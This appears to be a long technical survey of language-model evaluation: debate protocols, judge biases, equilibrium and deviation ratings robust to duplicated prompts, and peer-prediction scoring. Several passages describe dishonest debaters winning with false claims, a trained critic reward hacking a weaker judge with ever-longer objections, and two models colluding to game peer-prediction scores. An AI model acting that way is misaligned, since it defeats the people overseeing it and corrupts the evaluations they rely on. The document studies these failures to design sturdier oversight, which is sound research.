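A dishonest debater can also build an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that this can force a draw under classic rules, where a debater has to identify the error to win. Theorists have since designed protocols to prevent this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes one in which an honest debater who follows the rules almost always wins, whatever its opponent does. Under that protocol's predecessor, the honest debater's winning strategy could depend on the dishonest debater's strategy. Auto-Arena and ZeroSumEval use neither of these protocols.

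These theorems also assume debaters who play as well as possible. In a ranking the contestants differ in skill, so a strong debater can win with a false claim that a better opponent would have refuted. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) therefore measures a debater's win rate separately from the judge's accuracy, and has debaters argue both sides because some answers are easier to defend. Two invented cases show why the distinction matters:

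| | A wins when defending the true answer | A wins when defending the false answer | A's win rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Case 2 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

When A defends the false answer, it wins 30% of the time, so the judge is right 70% of the time. The average of 90% and 70% is 80%. Model A gets the same rating in both cases, but the judge is wrong twice as often in the second.

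### Evidence from real judges

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't improve. These results support using debate to inform people, but a ranking based on the judges' verdicts would still have given the win to the false side 42% of the time. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

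Debaters can also exploit human biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that 121 of 196 human verdicts (62%) favored the debater who exploited a bias. Of the eight verdicts based on inconsistencies in the story, only two favored that debater.

The judge's initial beliefs also matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their initial view. Falsehoods did worse only when people were already confident in the truth. In one experiment, true claims had a significant advantage when humans did the persuading, but not when language models did. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, which favors truth only where their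 beliefs are correct.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the clearest account of when a critic helps. Weaker models judged whether a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems were correct. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule about when critics help, and none involved open-ended writing.

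The judge's weaknesses matter more when models are trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions before a weaker judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. With a limit, the judge stayed accurate for longer than when the model trained without a critic. A length limit like Auto-Arena's therefore affects who wins as well as the cost.

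### What judges do with other models' responses

In a contest, judges see an answer together with what other models said about it. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated the effect of others' opinions on the answer from their effect on the judge. They had four small open models answer 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, in one to three sentences. Each model then answered again after reading the opinions of six named but fictitious people, who were all right, all wrong or evenly split. The same four models rated the new answers from 1 to 5, once without seeing those opinions and once with them. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini also rated the TruthfulQA answers in both ways.

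By one measure, wrong peers misled the models more than correct peers helped them. On TruthfulQA, a classifier estimated how likely each answer was to support the chosen falsehood. The average estimate was 14.2% when the models answered again without peers, 32.6% with wrong peers and 9.0% with correct ones. Some of the difference arises because the estimate could not fall by more than 14.2 points. Correct peers had the larger effect on the answers' similarity in meaning to the correct answer, raising the average from 0.622 to 0.710, while wrong peers lowered it to 0.602. Some of that rise may come from models copying the peers' wording.

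The judges also rated identical answers differently once they saw the peers. Guerra and colleagues estimated a number γ for each judge, which is positive if the judge gave higher ratings when it saw that all the peers were right and lower ratings when all were wrong. On TruthfulQA, Mistral's γ was +0.637. In their statistical model, six correct peers therefore multiplied the odds of a rating above any given mark by e^0.637, or about 1.9, and six wrong peers divided them by the same amount. γ was negative for Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, and close to zero for Qwen. Replacing one judge with another could therefore reverse the effect of showing the transcript.

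The ratings weren't very reliable even without peers. Agreement among the four open judges was 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rated correct answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32. When they could see the benchmark's correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The experiment used short invented opinions, not real debates, and stronger judges may be steadier. Still, an organizer can check with little extra work whether a debate transcript changes the ratings, by having each judge rate the answers first without it and then with it.

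### When a contest is worth its cost

Contests take a lot of computation because every pair of models compared needs its own matches. In Auto-Arena, each battle takes nine turns by the contestants and ten verdicts by the committee. The nine-model tournament had 18 pairings on 40 questions each, which made 720 battles, with 6,480 turns and 7,200 verdicts. In ordinary peer evaluation, nine models answering 40 questions would write only 360 answers, which could be reused to compare every pair.

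The expense is easiest to justify when a wrong answer looks right until somebody challenges it, as in mathematics or code, and when a rival can find errors that the judge would miss. Even then, a full debate may be unnecessary, since Elasky and colleagues found that rounds after the critic's first objection made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy. A contest also makes sense when the organizer wants to measure the skills it demands, such as negotiating or finding fault.

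A debate would probably do more harm than good for the story about the lighthouse keeper, because the model with the best story could lose by criticizing its rival's story badly. In one of Auto-Arena's role-play matches, Claude 3 Haiku began with a plain answer and then adopted the speaking style of its opponent, Command R+, so its later turns partly reflected its opponent's skill. In another match, two models correctly answered a question about an infinite series. The judges called the opening answers a tie, but after the debate they preferred GPT-4 Turbo for explaining the theory more fully, which matters to someone choosing a tutor but not to someone who only needs the right answer.

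Contests decided by rules also measure several skills at once. In ZeroSumEval's chess games, some models lost because they couldn't produce a legal move. Only a few models extracted any passwords, and one of them, o3-mini-high, had the lowest combined rating of all 13. Separate ratings for answering, criticizing and setting questions would show such differences.

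## Rating models so that duplicated prompts do not count twice

When a rating averages over prompts, a prompt that appears three times counts three times. Suppose that models X, Y and Z get these scores on two tasks, P and Q:

| | Task P | Task Q | Average | Average with P entered three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

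Model Y leads model X on average, but entering prompt P three times puts X ahead, even though the extra copies add no information. Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings have the same fault because they count every recorded win equally.

An organizer can delete exact copies, but many duplicates are reworded prompts or different-looking tests of the same skill. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example in which models A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks:

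| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 |

With the variant included, the averages become about 84, 85 and 88, and the ranking is reversed.

### Letting an opponent pick the tasks

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy is Nash averaging, which rates models at the equilibrium of the kind of game described earlier. One player picks a model, and an opponent picks a task to keep that model's score low.

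In the first example, let the opponent pick P with probability w. X then scores w on average and Y scores 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w), or 0.8 − 0.4w. The opponent does best by making the higher of the two as low as possible, which happens where they are equal:

$$w = 0.8 - 0.4w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.571$$

X and Y both score 0.571 and Z scores 0.5. In equilibrium, the model player picks X with probability 2/7 and Y with probability 5/7, which yields 0.571 on either task, so the opponent can't gain by switching. If P appears three times, the opponent can split its 4/7 weight on P among the copies in any way, but the total stays the same and so do all three ratings, a property called clone invariance.

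In the second example, the opponent puts about 70% of its weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3 at the equilibrium, so A and C tie at 85.06 and B gets 85. Adding the variant doesn't change these ratings, because the variant is slightly less effective than task 3 at holding down the scores and so gets no weight. With different scores, adding it could have changed the ratings, since the guarantee covers only exact copies.

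The same idea works for models that compete directly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three have equal Elo ratings. In Balduzzi and colleagues' calculation, adding a second copy of C puts B more than 120 Elo points ahead of A, because B usually beats both copies and A usually loses to both. In the Nash version, two players each pick a model, and the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the weight each. When the second copy is added, the two copies of C share one third, and all the models still tie.

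In some games, the opponent can choose between many equally good sets of weights. Nash averaging takes the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. Balduzzi and colleagues present the resulting ratings as invariant to copies, but their proof shows only that copying leaves the same equilibria available. The entropy rule may select a different one after copying. Suppose U scores 0.6 on both tasks, V scores 0.5 on P and 0.3 on Q, and W scores 0.35 on P and 0.5 on Q. U scores highest on both tasks, so all weights are equally good for the opponent. Even weights give V a rating of 0.40 and W a rating of 0.425. If P appears twice, even weights put two thirds of the total on P, which raises V to 0.433, lowers W to 0.40 and reverses their order. The guarantee holds when the equilibrium weights on the distinct tasks are unique, as in the example with X, Y and Z.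 Otherwise, it can fail for models below the top.

### What the ties mean

X and Y tie because the model player uses both. At any equilibrium, all models that a player picks with positive probability have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. Ties for first place are therefore common.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players of 54 Atari games, including a human baseline. The human tied with the best programs, and they concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs. On this reading, a tie shows that each of the tied players has strengths the others lack.

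Two models can also tie despite a large difference in performance. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applies Nash averaging to results for 25 language models on AgentBench, a benchmark of eight practical tasks such as using databases and shopping online. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the task weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.889, and the other six tasks had no effect on the ratings.

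On Atari data for eight programs, only four of the 54 games received any weight. When Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a player that moved at random, four games again received all the weight, but only one of them had received weight before. The scores also had to be on a common scale. Otherwise, the opponent would have put all its weight on a skiing game, only because that game's scores are large negative numbers.

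Ratings can also jump when the data barely change. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and C and A are almost even. If C wins 50.5% of its games against A, the three form a cycle and get the same rating. If C wins 49.5%, A beats both rivals and the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. C's rating then falls only slightly, but B's falls much further because B wins only 18% of its games against A, even though none of B's results have changed. Vote-based rankings can be fragile too. MIT's *Study* (2026), a news report on platforms that rank language models, describes research in which removing a tiny fraction of the votes changed which model came first.

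Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. They recommend maximal lotteries, a voting rule based on a two-player game in which each player picks a model. A player's payoff is the number of voters who prefer that player's model to the opponent's, minus the number who prefer the opponent's. On AgentBench, this rule puts GPT-4 alone in first place. The rule is invariant to copies of models, but copies of tasks can change the result. In the first example, P ranks X, Z, Y and Q ranks Y, Z, X, so every pair ties 1–1. With three copies of P, X beats both rivals by 3 to 1 and wins outright.

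Lanctot and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an evaluator may want an important task to count more. Liu and colleagues argue that an arena needs more than protection against copied models, because anyone can submit a prompt any number of times.

### Why language models need a third player

An opponent that simply minimizes scores is bad at choosing tasks for comparing models. If someone adds a task on which every model scores zero, the opponent will put all its weight on that task, and every model will tie at zero.

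A better examiner would look for prompts that separate the models, which requires comparing two models on the same prompt. The game then has three players, one who picks the prompt and two who each pick a model. This also matches arena data, where each vote compares two models on one prompt.

With the third player, the players' gains and losses no longer cancel. A prompt that separates two models benefits both the prompt player and the player with the better model. Such games can have several equilibria that produce different ratings, and computing even one can be hard.

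Liu and colleagues call the two model players the king and the rebel. The judge's preference, u, ranges from −1 when the rebel's response is clearly better to +1 when the king's is clearly better.

| Player | Chooses | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | a prompt | the size of u, regardless of its sign |
| King | a model | u |
| Rebel | a model | −u, or −1 if it picks the king's model |

Without the penalty for matching choices, the two players who choose models could both pick the same one. Every prompt would then produce a tie, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer any prompt. The published ratings are the ones calculated for the king player.

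A model's rating is its regret, which here means the change in the king's payoff from always playing that model while the other players keep to the equilibrium x:

$$r(a) = u_{\text{king}}(a, x_{\text{others}}) - u_{\text{king}}(x)$$

No rating can be positive, because at an equilibrium no player can gain by changing its own choice. Models that the king uses get a rating of zero, and the others get negative ratings.

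The ratings depend heavily on which equilibrium is chosen. In their test with 17 models, Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which no player randomizes. These come from five pairs of a prompt and a king, and any of the 16 other models can be the rebel. In each pair, the judge clearly prefers the king's response to every other model's response to that prompt. The king and the prompt player receive the maximum payoff, and the rebel loses by the same amount whatever it picks, so no player can gain by switching. But three different models appear as king in these equilibria, and a rating based on any one equilibrium would depend on a single prompt.

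### Choosing an equilibrium that ignores copies

Picking the equilibrium with the highest entropy doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −12. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. It also has a symmetric equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability 11/12.

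The symmetric equilibrium has an entropy of 0.574 and the lopsided ones have zero, so the rule picks the symmetric one. If both drivers get a second "straight" option that does exactly the same thing, the driver who goes straight in a lopsided equilibrium can split the probability evenly between the two, which raises the entropy to 0.693. The symmetric equilibrium's entropy rises only to 0.689, so the rule switches to a lopsided one and the ratings change.

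Liu and colleagues therefore replace ordinary entropy with affinity entropy, which takes account of how similar the options are. In the version they used,

$$H(x) = 1 - \sum_i \bigl[(Ux)_i\bigr]^2$$

where x lists the probabilities of the options. The matrix U comes from a table of similarities, in which 1 means that two options are exact copies and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The program computes the similarities from the options' payoffs, so it doesn't need to read the prompts.

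Suppose there are two different prompts, P and Q, and P appears three times. If the three copies have a total probability p and Q has probability q, the formula reduces to

$$H = 1 - p^2 - q^2$$

This is highest when p and q are both one half, no matter how p is divided among the copies. Ordinary entropy is instead highest when each of the four entries has probability one quarter, which would give P three quarters of the weight.

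The search for the equilibrium starts from the choices with the highest affinity entropy. The players respond only weakly to payoffs at first, then gradually more strongly until no player can gain noticeably by switching. Because copies don't affect the starting point, they don't affect the equilibrium the search is designed to reach either.

As a check, the researchers computed 127 other equilibria with different ratings and examined how well each player would do if the players chose different equilibria. The equilibrium from their procedure was the least risky of the 128. This makes it a reasonable choice, although the search didn't cover every equilibrium.

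### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Another approach is to let the players coordinate, as two drivers at a crossing do when a traffic light shows green to one and red to the other. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a choice for every player, here a prompt and two models, from a known probability distribution. Before the draw, each player decides whether to follow the mediator or always make one fixed choice. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would get a higher average payoff from a fixed choice than from following the mediator.

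The equilibrium is called "coarse" because each player decides whether to deviate before seeing its recommendation. *Correlated optimin* (2026) explains that the stricter correlated equilibrium also requires that no player can gain by deviating after seeing its own recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both conditions, as the special case in which the players' choices are independent.

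Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute. The conditions that define them are linear inequalities in the probabilities, and any mixture of two such equilibria is another one, so standard optimization programs can search the whole set. There are still many of them, so Liu and colleagues again use affinity entropy to choose one.

### How the ratings respond to copied prompts

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of equilibrium on arena-hard, a set of 500 prompts chosen to separate strong models. For each prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the responses from every pair of 17 models eight times, with each response shown first half the time. Across the 136 pairs, it made 544,000 comparisons in total.

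Before the researchers added any copies, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first under every method, though it tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo under the coarse correlated equilibrium.

The researchers then added copies of existing prompts, mostly ones on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, the model had fallen several places in the Elo ranking. It stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500 copies. When the researchers used ordinary entropy to choose the equilibrium, the ratings changed as they added copies.

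This experiment confirms that the computation works, since the method is designed to ignore exact copies. It provides little evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro deserved first place, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and clone invariance can't remove any preference it had for its own answers from the payoff table.

Liu and colleagues also simulated how ratings might influence what developers build. Each simulated model had its own level of competence in each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of them. In every round, developers made random improvements until they had a model that topped the ranking. Under Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialized in whichever skill the prompts tested most. If, for example, 50% of the testing concerns coding and 20% concerns poetry, a point of improvement in coding raises the average by 0.5 and a point in poetry by 0.2.

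Adding prompts that separated the average pair of models made the specialization worse. Under equilibrium ratings, new models improved in different skills from round to round, because coding prompts no longer separated the leading models once they were all good at coding. Over 32 trials, the range of skills shrank steadily under Elo but not under equilibrium ratings. The simulation demonstrates an incentive but can't measure its effect on real developers, who have goals besides leaderboard rank.

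### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid the problem of choosing an equilibrium by choosing the ratings directly. They start from a coarse correlated equilibrium σ and calculate what player p would gain by always choosing a′ instead of following the mediator:

$$r_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\bigl[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\bigr]$$

Here a is a combination of choices, σ(a) is its probability, G is the player's payoff, and the subscript −p stands for the choices of everyone else. Different equilibria can produce the same gains, so the gains may be unique even if the equilibrium isn't. Marris and colleagues find them by solving a series of linear programs:

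1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain from any fixed choice as small as possible.
2. Freeze the gains that determine this minimum. They are the final ratings of those choices.
3. Repeat with the remaining choices, keeping the frozen gains fixed, until every choice has a rating.

The procedure works on the example with X, Y and Z. Each model player receives its own model's score minus the other's, and the prompt player receives the absolute difference between the two scores. With probability 7/19, the mediator recommends task P and model X for both model players. With probability 12/19, it recommends task Q, with Y for one model player and Z for the other, and the two assignments are equally likely.

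A player who follows the mediator scores an average of 7/19 × 1 + 12/19 × 0.65, or about 0.779. The other player's score doesn't depend on whether this player deviates, so it cancels out of the comparison.

| Fixed choice | Average score | Deviation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always Y | 0.653 | −0.126 |
| Always Z | 0.500 | −0.279 |
| Always X | 0.368 | −0.411 |

Entering P three times changes none of these ratings. The order is now Y, Z, X, whereas in the two-player game X and Y tied ahead of Z. The difference comes from the prompt player's goal. Task Q separates Y from each of the others more than P does, and separates X from Z as well as P does, so Q gets most of the weight. Clone invariance therefore doesn't determine the ranking by itself, because the designer still has to decide what counts as a good prompt.

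Marris and colleagues prove that deviation ratings always exist, are unique and are never positive. They work for any number of players, whether or not the gains cancel. Several other properties matter in practice:

- A model that does at least as well as another in every situation can't get a lower rating.
- Exact copies of models or prompts change no rating.
- A model that randomly gives either X's or Y's response gets the corresponding average of their ratings.
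- Adding a bonus to a player's payoff has no effect if the bonus depends only on what the others choose.

Deviation ratings also fix the problem with the entropy rule in Nash averaging. In the earlier example with U, V and W, the two weaker models each get a rating of about −0.186 however many times P appears.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a collection of 18 tasks with known answers. They built the three-player game from each model's score on each task, as in the example above. Four models tied for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Simple averages and Elo ratings gave almost identical results, and both placed the four models at different ranks. Claude did especially well at generating code, Gemini at summarizing and GPT-4o at a word-grouping puzzle. The researchers defend the tie by arguing that models with different strengths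 are hard to rank without further assumptions. Someone who needs a model for summarizing would learn more from the scores on individual tasks.

### Relying on a few noisy prompts

A player that searches for the most useful prompts will ignore most of the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small subset of prompts strongly influenced their ratings. They say these prompts separate the leading models, which is the intended effect if the judge's verdicts are sound.

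However, the search also favors prompts with lucky or mistaken verdicts. Suppose two models are equally good and each verdict is a coin toss. The chance that all eight verdicts on a prompt agree is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128, so about four of 500 prompts will appear to separate the models perfectly. Averaging over all the prompts would mostly cancel out these accidents, but the prompt player is rewarded for finding them. A model judge's repeated verdicts on the same pair are also unlikely to be independent, so collecting more of them will not remove a consistent mistake.

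An organizer can reduce the danger by collecting new verdicts, preferably from other judges, on the prompts that receive the most weight. Recomputing the ratings without each of these prompts in turn would show whether first place depends on any one of them.

Concentrating influence in a few prompts can also make a ranking easier to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that ranking models by their mean win rate makes manipulation harder, because a developer has to improve on a broader set of tasks. That study didn't test equilibrium ratings. Equilibrium ratings protect against somebody submitting many copies of a prompt that favors their model, but a single new prompt that separates the leading models could still receive a lot of weight.

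### Near copies and the cost of a full table

Most duplicate prompts in an arena are near copies, such as two requests for a cover letter that differ in a few words, and the same model may answer them slightly differently. To test this, Liu and colleagues added small random changes of up to 0.01 to the payoffs of the copied prompts. As the number of these prompts grew to 1,000, the equilibrium rankings changed gradually, while the Elo ranking became steadily more distorted.

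The result is encouraging, but affinity entropy probably doesn't explain it. Under the published formula and settings, changes of this size make two copies count as almost entirely different. The stability more likely comes from the equilibrium, in which an almost identical prompt gives the prompt player little that is new. Reworded prompts can also change the judge's verdicts by far more than 0.01, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle them.

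These methods also need a result for every pair of models on every prompt. An arena usually has one vote on one pair for each prompt, so Marris and colleagues used LiveBench instead. With a hundred models, Liu and colleagues' design would require 4,950 × 500 × 8 verdicts, or almost 20 million. Scoring each response separately would require only 50,000 scores for the same models and prompts, but differences in how judges use a scale would again affect the results, and tasks with a wider spread of scores would gain influence.

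Computation is less of an obstacle. A game with 17 models and 500 prompts has 144,500 combinations. Deviation ratings would require at most 534 linear programs, one for each choice available to each player, and usually fewer. Liu and colleagues report that their methods can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that scaling beyond that would be difficult.

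### Should frequent requests count more?

Clone invariance treats repetition as irrelevant, which is right if one person pasted the same riddle 250 times. But if 250 people each asked for help with a cover letter, the repetition is evidence of what users need. The payoff table looks the same in both cases, so a rating method that uses only the table cannot distinguish them.

Balduzzi and colleagues list this loss of control among the limits of Nash averaging, since a user may have good reason to disagree with the weights it assigns. An average weighted by a customer service desk's actual requests is the better measure for someone choosing a model for that desk. Equilibrium ratings are more useful when nobody knows the future mix of requests or when the people submitting prompts have an interest in the result. An organizer could combine the two approaches by removing repeated submissions from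 the same source and then weighting the remaining prompts by how often real users make such requests.

Another option is to rank models separately for each kind of request. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) applied equilibrium evaluation to Arena votes on 15 models, grouping the votes by language and by whether the request involved code, mathematics or detailed instructions. With all the votes pooled, one model beat every other. The equilibria differed widely between groups, and DeepSeek R1 received no weight in one group and all of it in another. Some of this variation may be noise, because the study reported results for groups with as few as 100 comparisons across 105 pairs of models and treated pairs without votes as ties.

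The choice of weights may also make little difference. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which eight models build interactive data dashboards, kept the same ranking when every task had equal weight. Giving every topic equal weight swapped only DeepSeek and Gemini, whose error ranges already overlapped. Reweighting an existing table requires no new verdicts, so an organizer can try it before collecting the full table that an equilibrium rating needs.

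## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

Equilibrium ratings protect a ranking against copied prompts, but a model may still gain by giving a dishonest answer. Peer prediction aims to remove that gain by scoring each answer on how well it predicts the others, without asking a judge which answer is better.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; journal version 2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed the method for people who rate products, restaurants or research proposals. Paying each rater for agreeing with the next, an obvious way to encourage honesty, can reward lying. Suppose that half of all products are good, and that buyers have a good experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54%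 chance of a good experience. If the first buyer is paid for agreement, she does better by reporting a good experience.

Miller and colleagues treat the report as evidence instead. The organizer uses it to calculate the probability that another buyer will report a good experience, then pays the first buyer according to how accurate that forecast is. The payment has to follow a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest average score when they state the probability they believe. The simplest is the logarithmic rule, which gives a score of ln q when the forecast assigned probability q to what happened.

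A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. Saying 90% would lower the expected score to −0.76, and saying 50% would lower it to −0.69. A rule whose score was the stated probability of whatever happened would not be proper, because the forecaster would do best by saying 100%.

In the product example, the organizer forecasts a 54% chance of a good report after a bad one and a 71% chance after a good one. The unhappy buyer believes the 54%, so an honest report earns 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69 on average, and a false one earns 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. The honest report earns more as long as the next buyer is honest too. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium whenever different experiences lead to different forecasts. The organizer can multiply all the scores by a positive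 constant to make careful rating worth the effort, or add a constant to make every payment positive, without changing which report is best.

The scheme requires the organizer to know how the raters' experiences are related, and the raters to agree with the organizer about this. A rater who believes otherwise may change her report to move the forecast closer to her own. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters state their beliefs separately, preferably before they try the product. A rater may also have a good idea of what the next rater will like and report that instead of her own opinion. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest asking about each relevant quality separately, such as a restaurant's food, decor and service.

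### A worked example with two models

Suppose that two models read the story about the lighthouse keeper, and each privately decides whether the ending works. Each decides "yes" half the time, and the two reach the same verdict on 80% of stories. One model is the source, whose verdict earns the score, and the other is the target, whose verdict the organizer tries to predict. The source earns

$$\ln P(\text{target's verdict} \mid \text{source's verdict}) - \ln P(\text{target's verdict})$$

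The subtraction removes credit for anything the organizer could have predicted without the source. The source scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 if the verdicts match and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 if they differ. These scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

An honest source expects 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. The table compares this with other strategies.

| Source | Target | Verdicts match | Source's average score |
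|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | 80% | 0.193 |
| always says yes | honest | 50% | −0.223 |
| reverses its verdict | honest | 20% | −0.639 |
| reverses its verdict | reverses its verdict | 80% | 0.193 |
| always says yes | always says yes | 100% | 0.470 |

A model that lies while the other answers honestly lowers its own score. But if both reverse their verdicts, they match as often as before, and each earns the same score as if both had been honest. Two models that always say "yes" score even higher, as long as the organizer keeps using the same probabilities. An organizer who noticed the pattern would predict "yes" with certainty, with or without the source, and the score would fall to zero. The scheme's resistance to collusion therefore depends on how quickly the organizer updates the forecasts.

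### Getting the probabilities from a language model

For years, the need to know these probabilities in advance kept peer prediction out of most practical settings. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier ways around this. An organizer can give participants many similar tasks and learn from their reports how one participant's answers relate to another's. Or the organizer can ask participants to predict one another's answers as well as give their own. These predictions can also show when the majority is wrong. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the correct answer, Harrisburg, is more popular than people predict. Both approaches suit ratings and multiple-choice questions better than text, which has too many possible forms.

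Lu and colleagues get the probabilities from a language model. The model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. It can therefore estimate how likely a second review of a paper is, with and without the first review as input. Among reviews of machine learning papers, those by humans scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's.

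### Sources, targets and experts

Qiu and colleagues use the same idea to evaluate and train language models. They call the model that makes the predictions the expert. It can be much weaker than the participants, because it never has to decide which answer is right. For each question, source and target, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The source and the target both answer the question.
2. The expert reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, labeled "Alice" and "Bob". It then reads the new question and the source's answer.
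3. A program records the probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer, word for word.
4. The program repeats the calculation with all the source's answers removed.
5. The source earns the difference between the two logarithms.

With answers A(1) to A(n) and experts 1 to m, participant s has a total score of

$$S_s = \sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bigl[\ln P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P_j(A_t)\bigr]$$

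The target earns nothing, but every participant takes both roles. The main version of the algorithm lets a participant be its own target, a case the proofs exclude. An organizer should exclude it too, because a model would otherwise gain by giving long, improbable answers that predict themselves perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues expect better answers to score higher even when the other answers are worse. They argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who fails is no help in predicting the right answer. This works only if the expert can also infer those likely mistakes from a correct answer.

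The method takes more computing time than ordinary judging. With two participants of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and an expert of 7 billion, it took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor to handle about 37,000 questions. A judge of the same size took 10 to 30 hours to mark one participant's answers.

### What the theorems assume

The first theorem assumes shared beliefs. If the others are honest, a false answer gives the expert worse evidence, and a proper scoring rule can't give a worse forecast a higher score on average, so no source gains by being the only one to lie. An honest source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. This is the 0.193 in the example with two models. Altering answers without learning anything new can't increase their mutual information,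 so no dishonest equilibrium gives a higher average score than honesty.

That last step also requires the expert to account for how the participants are lying. In the proof, the expert at an equilibrium interprets each report using the strategy that produced it. A fixed language model doesn't have this information, and if its probabilities are fixed, the two models that always say yes earn 0.470 each. The three earlier answers in the expert's instructions help somewhat. If the target said yes every time, the expert might assign another yes a probability of 90% before seeing the source's answer and 95% after. The source would then earn only ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054.

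In the second, approximate theorem, each participant's and expert's beliefs are an independent draw from one population. If the others are honest, nobody can then expect to gain more than ε by lying. This holds with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of experts m and participants n are both large enough:

$$m, n \ge \frac{16(I_0 + L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0 + L_0}{\varepsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

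Here |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can count as evidence about another's, and L₀ limits how far two sets of beliefs can differ about the probability of an answer.

The theorem's condition requires many participants and experts. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and each question has four options, it requires 320 × ln(20 + 80), or about 1,470, participants and as many experts. If any text of up to 1,024 ordinary characters counts as a possible answer, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The proof mentions a term with ε² in place of ε, which would make the first figure several times larger. Fewer participants may be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the theorem can't explain good results from four participants and one expert.

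### Training a deceptive model to be accurate again

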